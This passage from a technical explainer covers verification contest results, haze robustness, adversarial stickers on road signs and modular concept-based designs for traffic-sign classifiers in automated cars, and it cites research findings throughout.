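| 48 × 48 | 0.91 million | 95.3% |
| 30 × 30 | 1.01 million | 81.5% |

For each of the three networks, the designers picked three GTSRB test images at random and set the distance ε to 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, presumably in brightness levels out of 255. This made 45 problems, or instances, and the tools had up to 480 seconds for each.

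| Contest | Proved robust | Counterexample found by the best tool | Left open by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 42 | 3 |
| 2025 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
| 2026 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

No tool proved any instance robust in any of these contests. α,β-CROWN, which combines the straight-line bounds and case splits of the two-neuron example and runs on a graphics card, was the best tool each time. In 2026 the runner-up on this benchmark found 22 counterexamples and the third tool found one. In 2023 a fourth tool, NeuralSAT, received 35 penalties, which the contest gives for an incorrect result or a missing counterexample.

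Ladner and colleagues give no reason for the fall from 43 to 36. In 2026 they tightened the check on counterexamples so that an altered image can no longer exceed ε even by a rounding error, which may explain some of the fall.

The counterexamples reveal a weakness in the networks themselves. Nine of the 45 instances allow a change of only one brightness level. Since only two instances remained unresolved in 2025, at least seven of those nine must have had a counterexample. A few of these may be trivial because the network misread the original image, but at the accuracies in the table, that would happen with fewer than one in nine images on average. Most of the readings therefore changed after an alteration that no driver could see.

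Binarization probably contributes to this. A neuron that can output only −1 or +1 jumps from one to the other when its total crosses zero, so a tiny change in the image can have the largest possible effect on the next layer. Binarization also makes proofs harder. If the verifier can't determine the total's sign, the neuron's interval becomes −1 to +1, and any tighter bounds on the total are lost.

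These results may not generalize to all sign classifiers. The networks are less accurate than the ConvNeXt network that reached 99.9% on GTSRB, and nine images a year is a very small sample. The contest has no benchmark with an ordinary, accurate network for classifying traffic signs, so its results don't show whether one would do better.

### Does size set the limit?

The number of parameters is a poor guide to what a verifier can handle. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 80 times as many as the largest of the traffic-sign networks. Some of those instances allowed changes to only one pixel, and others to all 150,528 brightness values. The same tool settled only 123 of 200 instances for two vision transformers, a newer type of network, although each had fewer than 80,000 parameters. The permitted change was one brightness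 level, and the designers had already removed the instances that a simpler method could prove.

(A tool called ACT reported all 200 transformer instances as proved, and no other tool found a counterexample to contradict it. In 2023 Marabou also reported all 200, and its developers then learned that a fault in an underlying program had made its results unreliable.)

The number of neurons that remain undecided matters more than the network's size, and it depends on the type of neuron, the training, ε and the number of pixels that can change. Size still matters when these factors stay the same. In the comparison of standard and wider networks, widening raised the timeout rate from 6.6% to 14.3% for one pair and from 2.4% to 4.0% for another, but made no difference for a third. Some researchers try to reduce the work by cutting a network into consecutive parts and verifying one part at a time.

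Verification is much easier when fewer inputs vary. One 2026 benchmark, apparently based on a Chinese collection of traffic signs, uses a small detector in which only two input values vary. Four tools settled all 39 instances, proving 11 and finding counterexamples for 28. Another benchmark covers indoor photographs from a camera that moves slightly. Three tools settled 99 of its 100 instances and proved 93 of them, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, whereas a car at 50 km/h travels almost half a metre between two video frames.

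### Haze instead of pixel noise

Fog changes every pixel of a picture a lot and in the same direction, so robustness to small, independent pixel changes is little evidence of robustness to fog. In 2021, Colin Paterson and colleagues published DeepCert, a method that instead checks robustness to haze, blur and changes of contrast. It supports both testing at chosen levels of these effects and formal verification, and they demonstrated it on GTSRB classifiers.

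Haze is the simplest of the three. A haze level *e* between 0 and 1 turns a pixel value *p* into

(1 − *e*) × *p* + *e* × *h*,

where *h* is the colour of the haze. At level 0 the picture is unchanged, and at level 1 only haze is left. At level 0.5 in white haze, a black pixel moves up by about 128 brightness levels, more than eight times the largest ε in the traffic-sign benchmark. Yet the verifier has only one number to vary, because *e* determines all 3,072 brightness values. It can pass the interval from 0 to 0.5 through the network and split it wherever the bound is too loose. The result is a haze level up to which the network reads that picture correctly.

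Hawkins uses this haze test in the British example. The network keeps its required mAP of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

To relate that haze level to road conditions, an engineer has to convert it into distance and visibility. In the standard model of daytime fog, the share of a sign's light that reaches the camera from a distance *d* is *e*^(−3*d*/*V*). Here *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718, and *V* is the visibility, the distance at which contrast has dropped to 5%. The haze level is one minus the share of light that reaches the camera.

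| Visibility | Haze level for a sign 80 m away | Distance at which the level is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.21 | 231 m |
| 300 m | 0.55 | 69 m |
| 100 m | 0.91 | 23 m |
| 50 m | 0.99 | 12 m |

Hawkins requires the car to detect stop signs within 80 metres. On this model, a sign at that distance stays at or below level 0.5 only if visibility is at least about 350 metres. When visibility is 100 metres, the haze result covers the sign only once the car is within 23 metres of it. A car at 50 km/h needs 32 metres to stop at a comfortable deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, so it would already have to be driving more slowly. A safety case could turn this into a condition of use, such as a maximum speed for each level of visibility, if the car can measure visibility.

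Even within that range, an mAP of 0.90 is a score over many images and guarantees nothing about any one sign. The formula also treats haze as an even layer of colour, whereas real fog blurs edges, reflects the car's own headlights at night and leaves drops on the windscreen. Most cameras adjust exposure and brighten dark areas, so pixel values are not proportional to light, and level 0.5 in the formula may not match 0.5 in the table. Haze is also only one of the six factors in Hawkins's requirements. A network could pass at level 0.5 with a clean, fully visible sign and fail at 0.3 when a branch covers part of it.

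Engineers can check part of this by photographing the same signs in clear air and in fog of measured visibility, then comparing the network's errors on the real and artificial pictures. Without that comparison, a haze level is mainly useful for choosing between networks.

### Altered signs and commercial cars

Unlike haze, stickers and tape change only a few pixels, but by a large amount. White tape on red paint can raise a brightness value by 200 levels, so a proof that covers changes of up to 15 levels (ε = 15) doesn't apply to it.

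In the best-known laboratory result, from 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. They had designed the stickers to fool a particular research classifier, with full knowledge of its weights. The classifier misread the sign in every picture taken in the laboratory and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

Commercial cars have also misread altered signs. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee made a small change to a 35 mph sign. The cameras in two Teslas from 2016 read it as 85, and the cars began to accelerate under cruise control. A newer version of the camera did not misread the sign.

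Neither result shows how common the weakness is. Ningfei Wang and colleagues made the first large-scale measurement of it on commercial sign-recognition systems, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. Some published attacks succeeded every time against particular functions of particular cars. Most did not work on other systems, and overall success was much lower than earlier laboratory work had suggested.

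Wang and colleagues think a major reason is memory. Once a commercial system has read a sign, it commonly stores it until the car has passed the place where the sign applies. To hide a sign from such a system, an attack has to work in every frame. If an attack works in 84.8% of frames and the frames are independent, it works in ten frames in a row only 19% of the time. Real frames are correlated, so the true figure would be higher, but a per-frame rate still clearly overstates the danger of hidden signs. Memory makes fake signs more dangerous, because a single successful reading may be enough for the system to store one.

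The memory is outside the classifier, so these tests don't show that a car maker's classifier is robust. A car might also still stop at a stop sign when its classifier is fooled. Anyone making a claim about tampering has to test the complete system with physical signs, and repeat the tests when the software changes.

### Robust images and unseen signs

Even if a verifier proved robustness up to ε = 15 around every correctly labelled image in GTSRB, the proofs might not cover the next frame of the same video. As the car moves forward, the edge of the sign shifts in the picture, and a pixel that was red becomes sky. One such pixel is enough to put the new frame outside the proven neighbourhood. An image of a different stop sign, on another street and in different light, is much further from the original image.

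The proofs would not show that a network can read new signs. A network that correctly read every image within 15 levels of a GTSRB picture and answered "80" to everything else would pass every one of these robustness checks and be useless on the road. Real networks don't behave like this, but the evidence for that comes from tests on new signs, not from the proofs.

Widening the neighbourhoods doesn't close the gap, because neighbourhoods of images from different classes eventually overlap. Suppose two pictures are identical except that one shows "30" and the other "80", and no pixel differs by more than 200 levels. At ε = 100 some image belongs to both neighbourhoods, and no network can give it both classes. Haze lowers the ε at which this happens. At haze level 0.9 the two pictures differ by at most 20 levels, so their neighbourhoods already overlap at ε = 10. Robustness is then the wrong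 requirement, and the car should treat the sign as unreadable. A monitor running alongside the classifier should recognise such inputs on the road.

A proof about unseen signs would need a formula for all the images that show a stop sign. Nobody has one, so the alternative is sampling. Even if a verifier proved robustness around one image of each of the 421 physical signs in the GTSRB test set, the upper bound on the failure rate for similar new signs would be 0.7%, the same as after an ordinary error-free test. The proofs would strengthen each of the 421 results, but lowering the bound would require testing more signs.

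## Deciding whether and where to split the network

Road authorities define a stop sign's exact shape, colours and lettering, but no part of an undivided classifier has a task that matches any piece of that definition. Splitting the classifier could create parts that do. The case for splitting rests on four claims: a part has a clearer specification than the whole, a smaller network is easier to verify, engineers can trace a fault to one part, and after a change they need to re-check only the part they changed. All four claims depend on the interface, which consists of the values one part passes to the next and the agreed meaning of those values.

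### A clearer specification

Two people looking at the same picture will usually agree on whether the sign has a red border. They can also identify unclear cases, such as a border that has faded to pink or is half covered by snow, and write down how to treat them. This gives a tester a clearer standard to check against than one of 43 sign labels.

The module still receives pixels, though, so a tester has to check this simpler description on examples. The description is also of little use unless the output measures what its name suggests. If the "red border" value also rises when a red van is parked behind the sign, the error passes to every later module that relies on that value.

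### Easier proofs

Programmers often verify a large program by proving something about each component and then combining the results. Kern and Teuber, in *Modular Verification of Neural Networks*, a research proposal from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, suggest doing the same with a neural network. The verifier needs a property of the values that the first part of the network passes to the second. It proves that the first part always produces values with this property, and that the second part gives the right answer whenever the property holds.

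Splitting a network with 50 undecided neurons into two parts with 25 each reduces the maximum number of cases from about 10¹⁵ to about 67 million in total.

It is hard to find a property of the values crossing the cut that is strong enough for the proof. Suppose an engineer cuts the two-neuron network from the previous section between its neurons and its scores. The proof fails if the first part guarantees only a separate range for each neuron, but succeeds if the first part guarantees that the two neurons' values add up to at most 2. In a real network, thousands of values cross a cut, and nobody knows in advance which fact about them will be enough.

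Splitting the network at a named feature suggests a property to prove, for example that the "digit 3" output exceeds 0.9 whenever the sign shows a 3. The part after the cut may be small enough to verify completely. But proving that the part before the cut has this property would require a formula that describes all images of a 3. Splitting therefore confines the unprovable part of the problem to the modules that process pixels but doesn't remove it.

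### Tracing faults and limiting re-checks

In the Belgian test, observers could tell from the Tesla's screen that the fault lay after the classifier. In *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, a review of driving systems, Kapse (2026) counts being able to locate a fault in this way among the main advantages of modules. Investigators can do this if the car records the interface values and they can determine what each value should have been.

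Sometimes a fault involves more than one part. Suppose a digit module often reads 3 as 8 in dim light, and the next network has learned to treat a dim 8 as a 3. The system gives the right answer until someone repairs the digit module. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, call such a repair a self-defeating improvement, which they define as one that improves one model but makes a later one worse, even after engineers retrain the later one.

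Wu and colleagues produced the effect in a system that finds cars and pedestrians with a pair of cameras. One network estimates disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the left and right pictures and is used to calculate distance. Other networks use the result for detection. Wu and colleagues trained a disparity network that reduced the average error from 1.28 to 1.21, and retrained the detectors. With one detector design, average precision fell from 39.9% to 38.8% for cars and from 34.4% to 27.6% for pedestrians. With another, it fell by about a point for cars and hardly changed for pedestrians.

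The new disparity network was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, where its error rose from about 1.1 to 1.2 and where most of the cars were. The pedestrian result is harder to explain, because the test covered only pedestrians within 20 metres. Wu and colleagues traced it to the detector's training data, which included distant pedestrians whose outlines had become noisier. When they left distant pedestrians out of the training, the new disparity network improved pedestrian detection.

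Re-checking only the changed part is safe if the interface specification covers everything the later parts rely on. A specification that limits only the average error does not cover enough. Separate limits for near and distant points would have exposed the problem before anyone retrained a detector. A digit module would similarly need separate limits for small, dim and partly hidden digits. Even then, it is worth testing the whole system after each change, because the test takes little effort and may catch problems the limits miss.

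### Four places to cut

| Cut | What crosses the interface | What engineers can specify there |
|---|---|---|
| Between pipeline stages | A box, then a class and a confidence | Position error, missed signs, delay |
| Between groups of similar signs | The image and the name of its group | Which signs belong to each group |
| One module per class | A yes or no for each class, with a confidence | Error rates for each class |
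| At visual features | Named features, such as "octagon" or "digit 3" | Which features each sign must have |

Most cars already separate finding, classifying and tracking signs. Kapse objects that a box and a label omit the surrounding scene. For example, a plate below a speed-limit sign may restrict the limit to school hours, but if the detector's box encloses only the round sign, the classifier never receives the plate. This split also leaves the classifier itself undivided.

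The engineering company FEV offers car makers two ways to divide the network. FEV's *Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the first, in which specialised classifiers handle groups of signs that look alike. GTSRB has eight speed limits, so a classifier for that group can make 56 different confusions, compared with 1,806 across the whole dataset. But those 56 are the confusions that matter most. Most methods in the GTSRB competition got the number wrong, not the kind of sign, so this split still leaves the harder decision to a single classifier. If the system picks the wrong group, the specialised classifier cannot give the right answer. FEV therefore adds a "rejection" class and a confidence threshold.

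FEV's other design has one classifier each for shape, border, background, text and symbol. Engineers can take much of the specification from sign regulations, which describe signs in these terms. FEV presents both designs as filling the gap that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves on architecture, but its brochure contains no test results for either.

### One module per class

Pan and Rajan (2020), in *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, split networks that had already been trained. They used 16 small networks, each of which sorts greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, letters, Japanese characters or clothes into ten classes.

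To extract the module for the digit 0, they ran training images of 0 through the network and removed connections to neurons that stayed inactive. The remaining network classified every picture as 0. They then ran images of other digits, restored the connections most important for rejecting them, and merged the nine other outputs into a single "not 0". All ten modules process each picture. If exactly one outputs a yes, the picture is assigned to that module's digit. Otherwise, the most confident module determines the class.

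Together, the modules were almost as accurate as the original networks, with an average loss of 0.01 percentage points. However, they overlapped considerably, with average overlap ranging from 0.40 to 0.75 on a scale where 0 means two modules share nothing and 1 means they are identical. Another version of the method produced modules with far less overlap, but its average accuracy was 23%, compared with 10% for guessing.

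Swapping modules was also unreliable. In 40 trials, Pan and Rajan replaced one module with its counterpart from a deeper network. Accuracy rose in ten trials but fell by 0.76 points on average. Replacement did help when the old module was clearly bad. A network trained on only 500 examples of the digit 5, against 6,000 of each other digit, improved from 96.8% to 98.7% with a better "5" module. When they combined the ten digit modules with modules for A and B from a different network, accuracy was 83.4%, compared with 91.5% for a network trained on all twelve classes. The modules had not been trained to distinguish those letters from digits, and a confidence of 0.9 in one network may not mean the same as 0.9 in another.

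Splitting the network this way does little for a safety case. The question "Is this a stop sign?" is as hard to specify for a module as for the whole classifier. In the cases where accuracy was maintained, about a third of each module's connections were inactive, so ten modules together contain more than six times as many active connections as the original network.

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, explain why such modules can look better than they are. Test accuracy is a poor measure of how a network behaves on inputs where a small change would alter its decision, so they compared the split and original networks on the 20% of inputs where the decision was closest. A split passed if the two networks disagreed on at most 10% of these inputs, no two modules overlapped by more than half, and each module was at least 30% smaller than the original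 network. A language network that sorts text into 14 topics passed. The same type of network failed on a four-topic task, and both image networks failed in every configuration. Whenever the image modules became more distinct, they agreed less with the original network.

Lee and colleagues attribute this to features that many classes share. That is plausible for traffic signs, since dozens of them have a red border and a classifier doesn't need to learn it separately for each. Their evidence comes from two image networks tested on one collection of small photographs, so it may not hold for other networks or images. Still, it suggests splitting the network at the shared features instead of between the classes.

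### Finding concepts inside a trained network

Schwalbe and Schels, two engineers at the car-parts supplier Continental, proposed finding human concepts that a network has learned by itself and splitting the network there (*Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, 2020).

They begin with a template for the safety argument, whose top claim is that a system based on a neural network is acceptably safe to operate. One branch covers the development process and includes splitting the network as a remedy for models that are too complex to assess. Another covers the finished network and has to show that a dangerous systematic fault is improbable. This claim is supported by representative tests, robustness checks, and evidence that the network uses the right concepts and reasons sensibly with them. In their example, a classifier for speed-limit signs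 must be able to detect and distinguish digits. A network that told 30 from 80 by the houses in the background might pass a test, but there would be no evidence that it used the right concepts.

To find a concept, they take the numbers *f*(*x*) that one layer produces for an image *x* and train a small detector on them:

concept score = σ(*w* · *f*(*x*) + *b*)

Here *w* · *f*(*x*) multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, *b* sets the threshold, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Training changes only *w* and *b*, not the network. If some choice of *w* gives high scores where the sign shows a 3 and low scores elsewhere, the layer represents that digit in a form engineers can read out.

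The splitting procedure has six steps:

1. Identify the concepts the network has learned.
2. Prune it radically, deleting connections with small weights.
3. Find where the remaining network divides into a part that produces the concepts and a part that interprets them.
4. Cut there.
5. Test the result, and retrain it if necessary.
6. Assess the smaller parts, and repeat the procedure on any that are still too complex.

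A companion procedure, concept enforcement, turns the concepts into rules that a verifier can check. For a sign classifier, one rule might be that the network may output "30" only if the picture contains a 3. If the network breaks a rule, engineers retrain it with counterexamples or a modified penalty.

### The search for the digit 3

Schwalbe and Schels tested the search for concepts on a convolutional network that classified 15 of the GTSRB classes, five of them speed limits, with 98.2% accuracy. They placed their detector after the third of four convolutional blocks and slid it across the picture with a window of 3 by 4 values. The window had to cover a complete digit, because the lower halves of 3 and 5 look the same.

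They measured success by intersection over union, pooled over all test images. The table shows results for the digit 3, averaged over ten runs, with three of the training penalties they compared. Pretraining means first training the detector to answer yes or no for single windows.

| Training penalty | With pretraining | Without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.473 | 0.094 |
| Mean squared error | 0.423 | 0.025 |
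| Overlap itself | 0.264 | 0.325 |

The best score, 0.473, is below the 0.5 that testers commonly require to count a single detection as correct. At this score, a detector that always marked an area of the right size would cover about 64% of the digit. The same score could come from a detector that locates the digit perfectly in 47% of the images and marks nothing in the rest. The second detector would be much worse for an interface, but the pooled score doesn't distinguish the two.

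An interface may only need to indicate whether the first digit is a 3, not give an exact position. The closest figure comes from pretraining, where the yes-or-no answers were right 91% of the time on average. That test used equal numbers of windows with and without the digit, so the 91% isn't directly comparable with the classifier's 98.2%. Still, a classifier that relied on this output would probably make more mistakes than the original network.

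The original network evidently uses information about the digits that the detector didn't capture. If engineers split the network at this layer and passed on only the named concepts, that information would be lost. If they also passed on the layer's other values, the network would stay accurate, but most of the values reaching the second part would have no agreed meaning. The second part then could not be a simple table from features to sign types, and engineers could not specify it without referring to the first.

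The weakness may lie in the detector rather than the network, since a different layer or a better search method might find the digit more reliably. Schwalbe and Schels also tested only the search for concepts and did not prune or cut the network, so the drawbacks of doing so remain unknown. Their result is some evidence that the classifier responds to digits, which their safety argument requires concept analysis to show, but it is too weak to support an interface. Training separate modules for colour, shape and symbol avoids the search because engineers choose the features in advance.

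### What a cut can lose

When a network is split, the later part can use only the information that the earlier part passes on. An undivided network would therefore be at least as accurate as a split one, given unlimited data and perfect training. For example, if a classifier passes on only its most probable answer, the car cannot weigh the expected losses of acting on a speed limit of 30 against those of acting on 80. Passing on the probabilities solves this, but the interface specification must then define what a value of 0.6 means, and someone must check that the probabilities are accurate.

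Because real training data is limited, named features can help. Schwalbe and Schels cite earlier work in which teaching a network intermediate concepts improved its performance. Measurement is needed to tell whether a particular split reduces accuracy.

Car makers are having the same argument about the whole driving system. The London company Wayve sells an end-to-end system. Its vice-president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, argues in TimesLIVE's *The startup teaching cars to drive like humans, not computers* (2026) that pre-programmed safety logic becomes brittle in situations its programmers did not foresee. Nissan, a Wayve customer, calls the system the most advanced but finds it hard to see how it makes decisions. Siddartha Khastgir, who studies safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, expects end-to-end systems to be quicker to develop but would not call either approach safer.

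Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has moved part of the way from separate modules towards a single model. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the industry's early collection of specialised modules as "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale. Waymo now prefers fewer, larger models, so that data rather than human assumptions determine what is relevant. But it rejects a single model from pixels to steering, and a separate system checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. The chipmaker NVIDIA uses both a conventional system and a reasoning model. Each proposes a path and a further layer chooses between them, according to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored report on a Japanese industry summit. All these companies have products to sell, and none of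 these statements comes with a comparison of the two designs.

### Measurements from driving tests

Bench2Drive, a simulator benchmark, includes short routes that test how a car responds to traffic signs. *Scene-Adaptive VLA* (2026) lists a score of 14% for UniAD, an older end-to-end system with distinct modules for tracking, mapping and prediction. It lists 82% for SimLingo, which builds on a vision-language model. LinkVLA, which also builds on one, reaches 84% in *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026). The newer systems also differ in their training, so the gap doesn't show how much the modules affect the score. The tables also don't include a conventional pipeline with separately trained parts.

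High scores can also hide basic failures. *Safe2Drive* (2026) reports that SimLingo and another leading model, LEAD, often ran red lights even in clear, sunny weather. *LaWanle* (2026) found that leading end-to-end models could not reliably complete an ordinary turn, although they come close to or beat the human driver on a popular benchmark.

*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for an explicit sign interface. It tested the planning stage alone, in 5,800 simulated scenes covering 34 signs. A run counted as a success if the car obeyed the sign and reached its destination. Standard planners with no access to the sign rules succeeded in 2.9% to 9.0% of runs. One of them succeeded in 72.3% after further training with the signs supplied as data.

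Smirnova and colleagues then hid each sign's identity from the trained planner but kept the sign in the scene as an unidentified object. Across 580 paired runs, the car obeyed the sign 90.3% of the time when the planner received its identity and 28.9% when it did not. Compliance at pedestrian crossings stayed at 100%, because the road markings and pedestrians provided the same information. The planner clearly used the sign's identity, and an investigator could have checked that value after a violation. But the simulator identified every sign correctly, so the experiment does not show what happens when a classifier misreads one. It also did not include an end-to-end system that works from camera images.

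Vision-language models might help with signs whose meaning depends on context, such as a speed limit that applies only on school days. Zhao and colleagues see this as a potential advantage of LLaVA, which writes out the name of the sign instead of choosing from a fixed list. But general models are not yet dependable drivers. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) let four of them steer a Toyota Corolla slowly around a course of cones in a car park. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt, and no other attempt got past the halfway point.

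End-to-end systems also give an assessor less evidence of safety. The review *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that the public evidence consists mainly of benchmark results, and that formal verification is far behind. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a compromise, which is to train the parts together but keep readable values at the interfaces. Joint training can recover some of the lost accuracy, but engineers then have to check that "digit 3" still means the digit 3, because training may have put other useful information into the same value.

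Traffic signs suit a fixed interface better than most things a car encounters. People designed them from a small set of shapes, colours and symbols so that drivers could tell them apart, whereas no official list of features defines a pedestrian about to step into the road. The digits are the most valuable place to split the network, because a single digit distinguishes 30 from 80, and confusing the two is dangerous. To measure any loss in performance from this split, engineers would have to compare the modules with an undivided classifier trained on the same images, and count the dangerous confusions separately from the harmless ones.

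## Building a classifier from separately trained feature modules

In *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models* (2024), Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues at Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, built a sign classifier that was divided by feature from the start. They listed the visual features of the signs in GTSRB, trained a separate network to detect each one, and combined the networks' outputs into a sign type.

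### From features to a sign type

They describe the 43 classes with 43 features, which they call concepts. The equal numbers are a coincidence. The concepts are four main colours, two border colours, four shapes, eight digits and 25 symbols, such as a bicycle or a curve to the left. The digits 4 and 9 are left out because no speed limit in GTSRB contains them. A table lists the concepts each class must have, so every class gets a code of 43 ones and zeros. The code for 120 km/h has ones for round shape, red border, white main colour and the digits 0, 1 and 2, and zeros everywhere else.

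Each concept module is a ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers. It receives the whole picture of the sign and outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 that its concept is present. Because developers train each module separately, they can change one without affecting the others.

Heidemann and colleagues compared three ways to assign a class from these outputs. The nearest-centroid method picks the class whose code is closest to the outputs. It needs no training, and a person can check it by reading the table. A decision tree applies a series of tests learned from data, such as whether the output for "red border" is above some threshold. A random forest combines the predictions of many trees. Each method used either the confidences or those values rounded to 0 or 1.

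| Method | Accuracy with rounded outputs | Accuracy with confidences |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest centroid | 96.01% | 97.66% |
| Decision tree | 96.27% | 96.10% |
| Random forest | 96.53% | 97.04% |

The simplest method gave the best result, provided it used the modules' confidences without rounding them to 0 or 1. Suppose that for a blurred 30 sign, the module for the digit 3 outputs 0.4, the one for 8 outputs 0.3, and all the other modules are correct. Rounding turns both values into 0, so the remaining features describe a round white sign with a red border and the digit 0. Eight classes are then equally close: the six two-digit speed limits, 100, and the empty red ring that bans all vehicles. Without rounding, 30 is the closest class.

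### Hamming distance and the Yield sign

The table exposes some weaknesses before anyone trains a network. The Hamming distance between two codes is the number of positions in which they differ, which is also the number of modules that must be wrong to turn one code into the other. At a distance of 1, a single wrong module can produce the other sign's code. At 2, a single error can leave the result equally far from both codes, so the system can detect the error but can't tell which sign is right. At 3, the result after one error is still closer to the correct sign's code.

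A Yield sign is a white triangle with a red border and no symbol. Warning signs look the same but have a symbol, so the Yield sign's distance was 2 from the children-crossing sign and 1 from nearly every other triangular sign. If a module missed the symbol on a warning sign, the classifier would report "Yield". Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, built a similar classifier with a single concept for triangles, and it classified a roadwork sign as Yield after missing only the construction symbol. Falsely detecting a symbol on a Yield sign is more dangerous, because the classifier would report a warning sign and the car may not give way.

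Because the Yield triangle points down and the others point up, Heidemann and colleagues replaced "triangular" with two concepts, one for each direction. A Yield sign and a warning sign differ in both, so the distance between them rose from 1 to 3 for most warning signs and from 2 to 4 for children crossing. They made this change in the table before training the modules. In a finished system, the same repair would require two new modules and leave the other 42 unchanged.

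To measure the effect, they randomly flipped up to 5% of the correct concept values for GTSRB images. With one triangle concept, accuracy fell much faster for Yield than for the other classes, whichever method combined the values. Training the trees and forests on data with such errors made most classes more robust but hardly helped Yield. With two triangle concepts, Yield was far more robust and the other classes barely changed.

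Random flips are less harmful than real errors, which may be correlated. The modules for upward and downward triangles use the same edges in the image, so a bent or blurred sign could mislead both. Those two errors are enough to bring a Yield sign's output closer to a warning sign's code than to its own, even when the two codes are a distance of 3 apart.

Some pairs of signs can stay close together. The signs for pedestrians and for children crossing still differ in only one concept, and Heidemann and colleagues think that confusing them is unlikely to affect safety. Engineers could compare the distance between each pair with the severity they have assigned to confusing the two signs, and add concepts where the distance is short and the confusion is severe.

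### How a false 1 turns 20 into 120

The 20 and 120 speed limit signs need this treatment. They have the same shape and colours, and the table records which digits are present but not their order or number, so the two codes differ only in the digit 1. If a scratch or shadow to the left of the 2 makes the module for the digit 1 respond, the classifier reads 20 as 120 km/h, a speed at which a car has 36 times as much kinetic energy.

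Confidences don't help distinguish 120 from 20. Their codes differ only in the output for the digit 1, so the nearest-centroid method ranks 120 above 20 whenever that output is above 0.5.

Suppose engineers add the concept "three digits", which is present on the signs for 100 and 120. The distance between 20 and 120 becomes 2. Let *a* be the output for the digit 1 and *b* the output for "three digits". Apart from terms that both signs share, the squared distance is *a*² + *b*² from the code for 20 and (1 − *a*)² + (1 − *b*)² from the code for 120. The second is smaller only if

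*a* + *b* > 1.

If the new module outputs 0.05, a false 1 with a confidence of 0.9 no longer causes a misreading, because the sum is 0.95. A false 1 with a confidence of 0.97 still causes one. If the outputs are rounded, the two signs tie, and the system can reject the reading. The new concept doesn't help distinguish 100 from 120, because both have three digits and still differ only in the 2.

The training data is also a problem. In GTSRB, the signs for 100 and 120 are the only ones with three digits and the only ones with a 1, so every image would have the same label for both concepts. Training would therefore not force either module to count digits.

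Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, tested pairs like this with computer-generated scenes of solid shapes. They trained a network on scenes in which a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a faceted ball) always appeared together, then tested it on scenes in which the two shapes appeared independently. It was 99.5% accurate for the torus and 43.1% for the icosphere. The network had evidently learned to recognise the torus and reported an icosphere whenever it found a torus. To separate "three digits" from "digit 1", developers would need pictures in which only one of them is present, such as the German 10 km/h sign or an artificial sign reading 230.

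Giving the digits positions may be a better repair. The speed limits in GTSRB have seven possible first digits, two possible second digits (0 and 2) and one possible third digit (0), so ten modules could replace the present eight. The codes for 20 and 120 would then differ in five places, and those for 100 and 120 in two. But each module would have to determine its digit's position. An older speed-limit reader did this by splitting the number into separate digits before reading them. *Modular Traffic Sign Recognition applied to on-vehicle real-time visual detection* (2009) reports that this reader failed on 11% of signs in French road videos. Most of these failures were missed signs, usually because noise or an obstruction kept the reader from separating the digits.

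### Strong modules, weak modules and more data

Heidemann and colleagues measured each module by its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on images that contain the concept and its accuracy on images that do not. This prevents a module for a rare symbol from scoring well by always reporting that the symbol is absent. The mean over all modules was 97.55%. The module for the word "stop" scored highest, at 99.996%, and the module for an arrow pointing to the bottom left scored lowest, at 83.333%.

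That arrow appears on the "keep left" sign, which has only 90 test images. The module's score of 83.333% is exactly what it would get by finding the arrow in 60 of those images and never reporting it falsely. At 30 images per physical sign, the 90 images show just three signs, and the module may have missed one of them completely. The left-curve symbol has 60 test images, or two signs. Even an error-free result on three signs would rule out only miss rates above 63%, so the scores for these modules are weak evidence of how they would perform on the road.

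The researchers then tried to improve four weak modules with pictures from African, Arabic and Belgian sign collections. They trained each module ten times with and without the extra pictures and tested it on GTSRB.

| Concept | Positive test images | GTSRB only | With extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclamation mark ("attention") | 390 | 91.1% | 95.5% |
| Arrow to bottom left | 90 | 84.5% | 89.2% |
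| Curve to the left | 60 | 93.7% | 96.8% |
| Roundabout arrows | 90 | 95.7% | 97.6% |

All four averages rose, but only the gain for the exclamation mark was larger than the usual variation between training runs. The whole classifier's accuracy rose from 97.66% to 97.83%, which means it classified about 21 more of the 12,630 test images correctly. Heidemann and colleagues had picked the weak modules by their scores on these same test images, so the gain on new images could be smaller.

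The method is more convincing than the size of the gain. A module can learn from any dataset that contains examples of its concept, even if the dataset covers other countries and other sign types. To train an undivided classifier on the same datasets, developers would first have to match their classes, then retrain the network and recheck every class.

Costa de Araujo and colleagues provide some evidence that modules make faults easier to trace. In their classifier, a single network detects all 43 concepts and a small second network turns them into a class. It misread 285 test images, and each had at least one wrong concept, so an investigator would always have found an error in the intermediate values. But the codes offer little protection against such errors. Of the 342 images with any wrong concept, the classifier got the sign right in only 57, or one in six.

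### What concept leakage means

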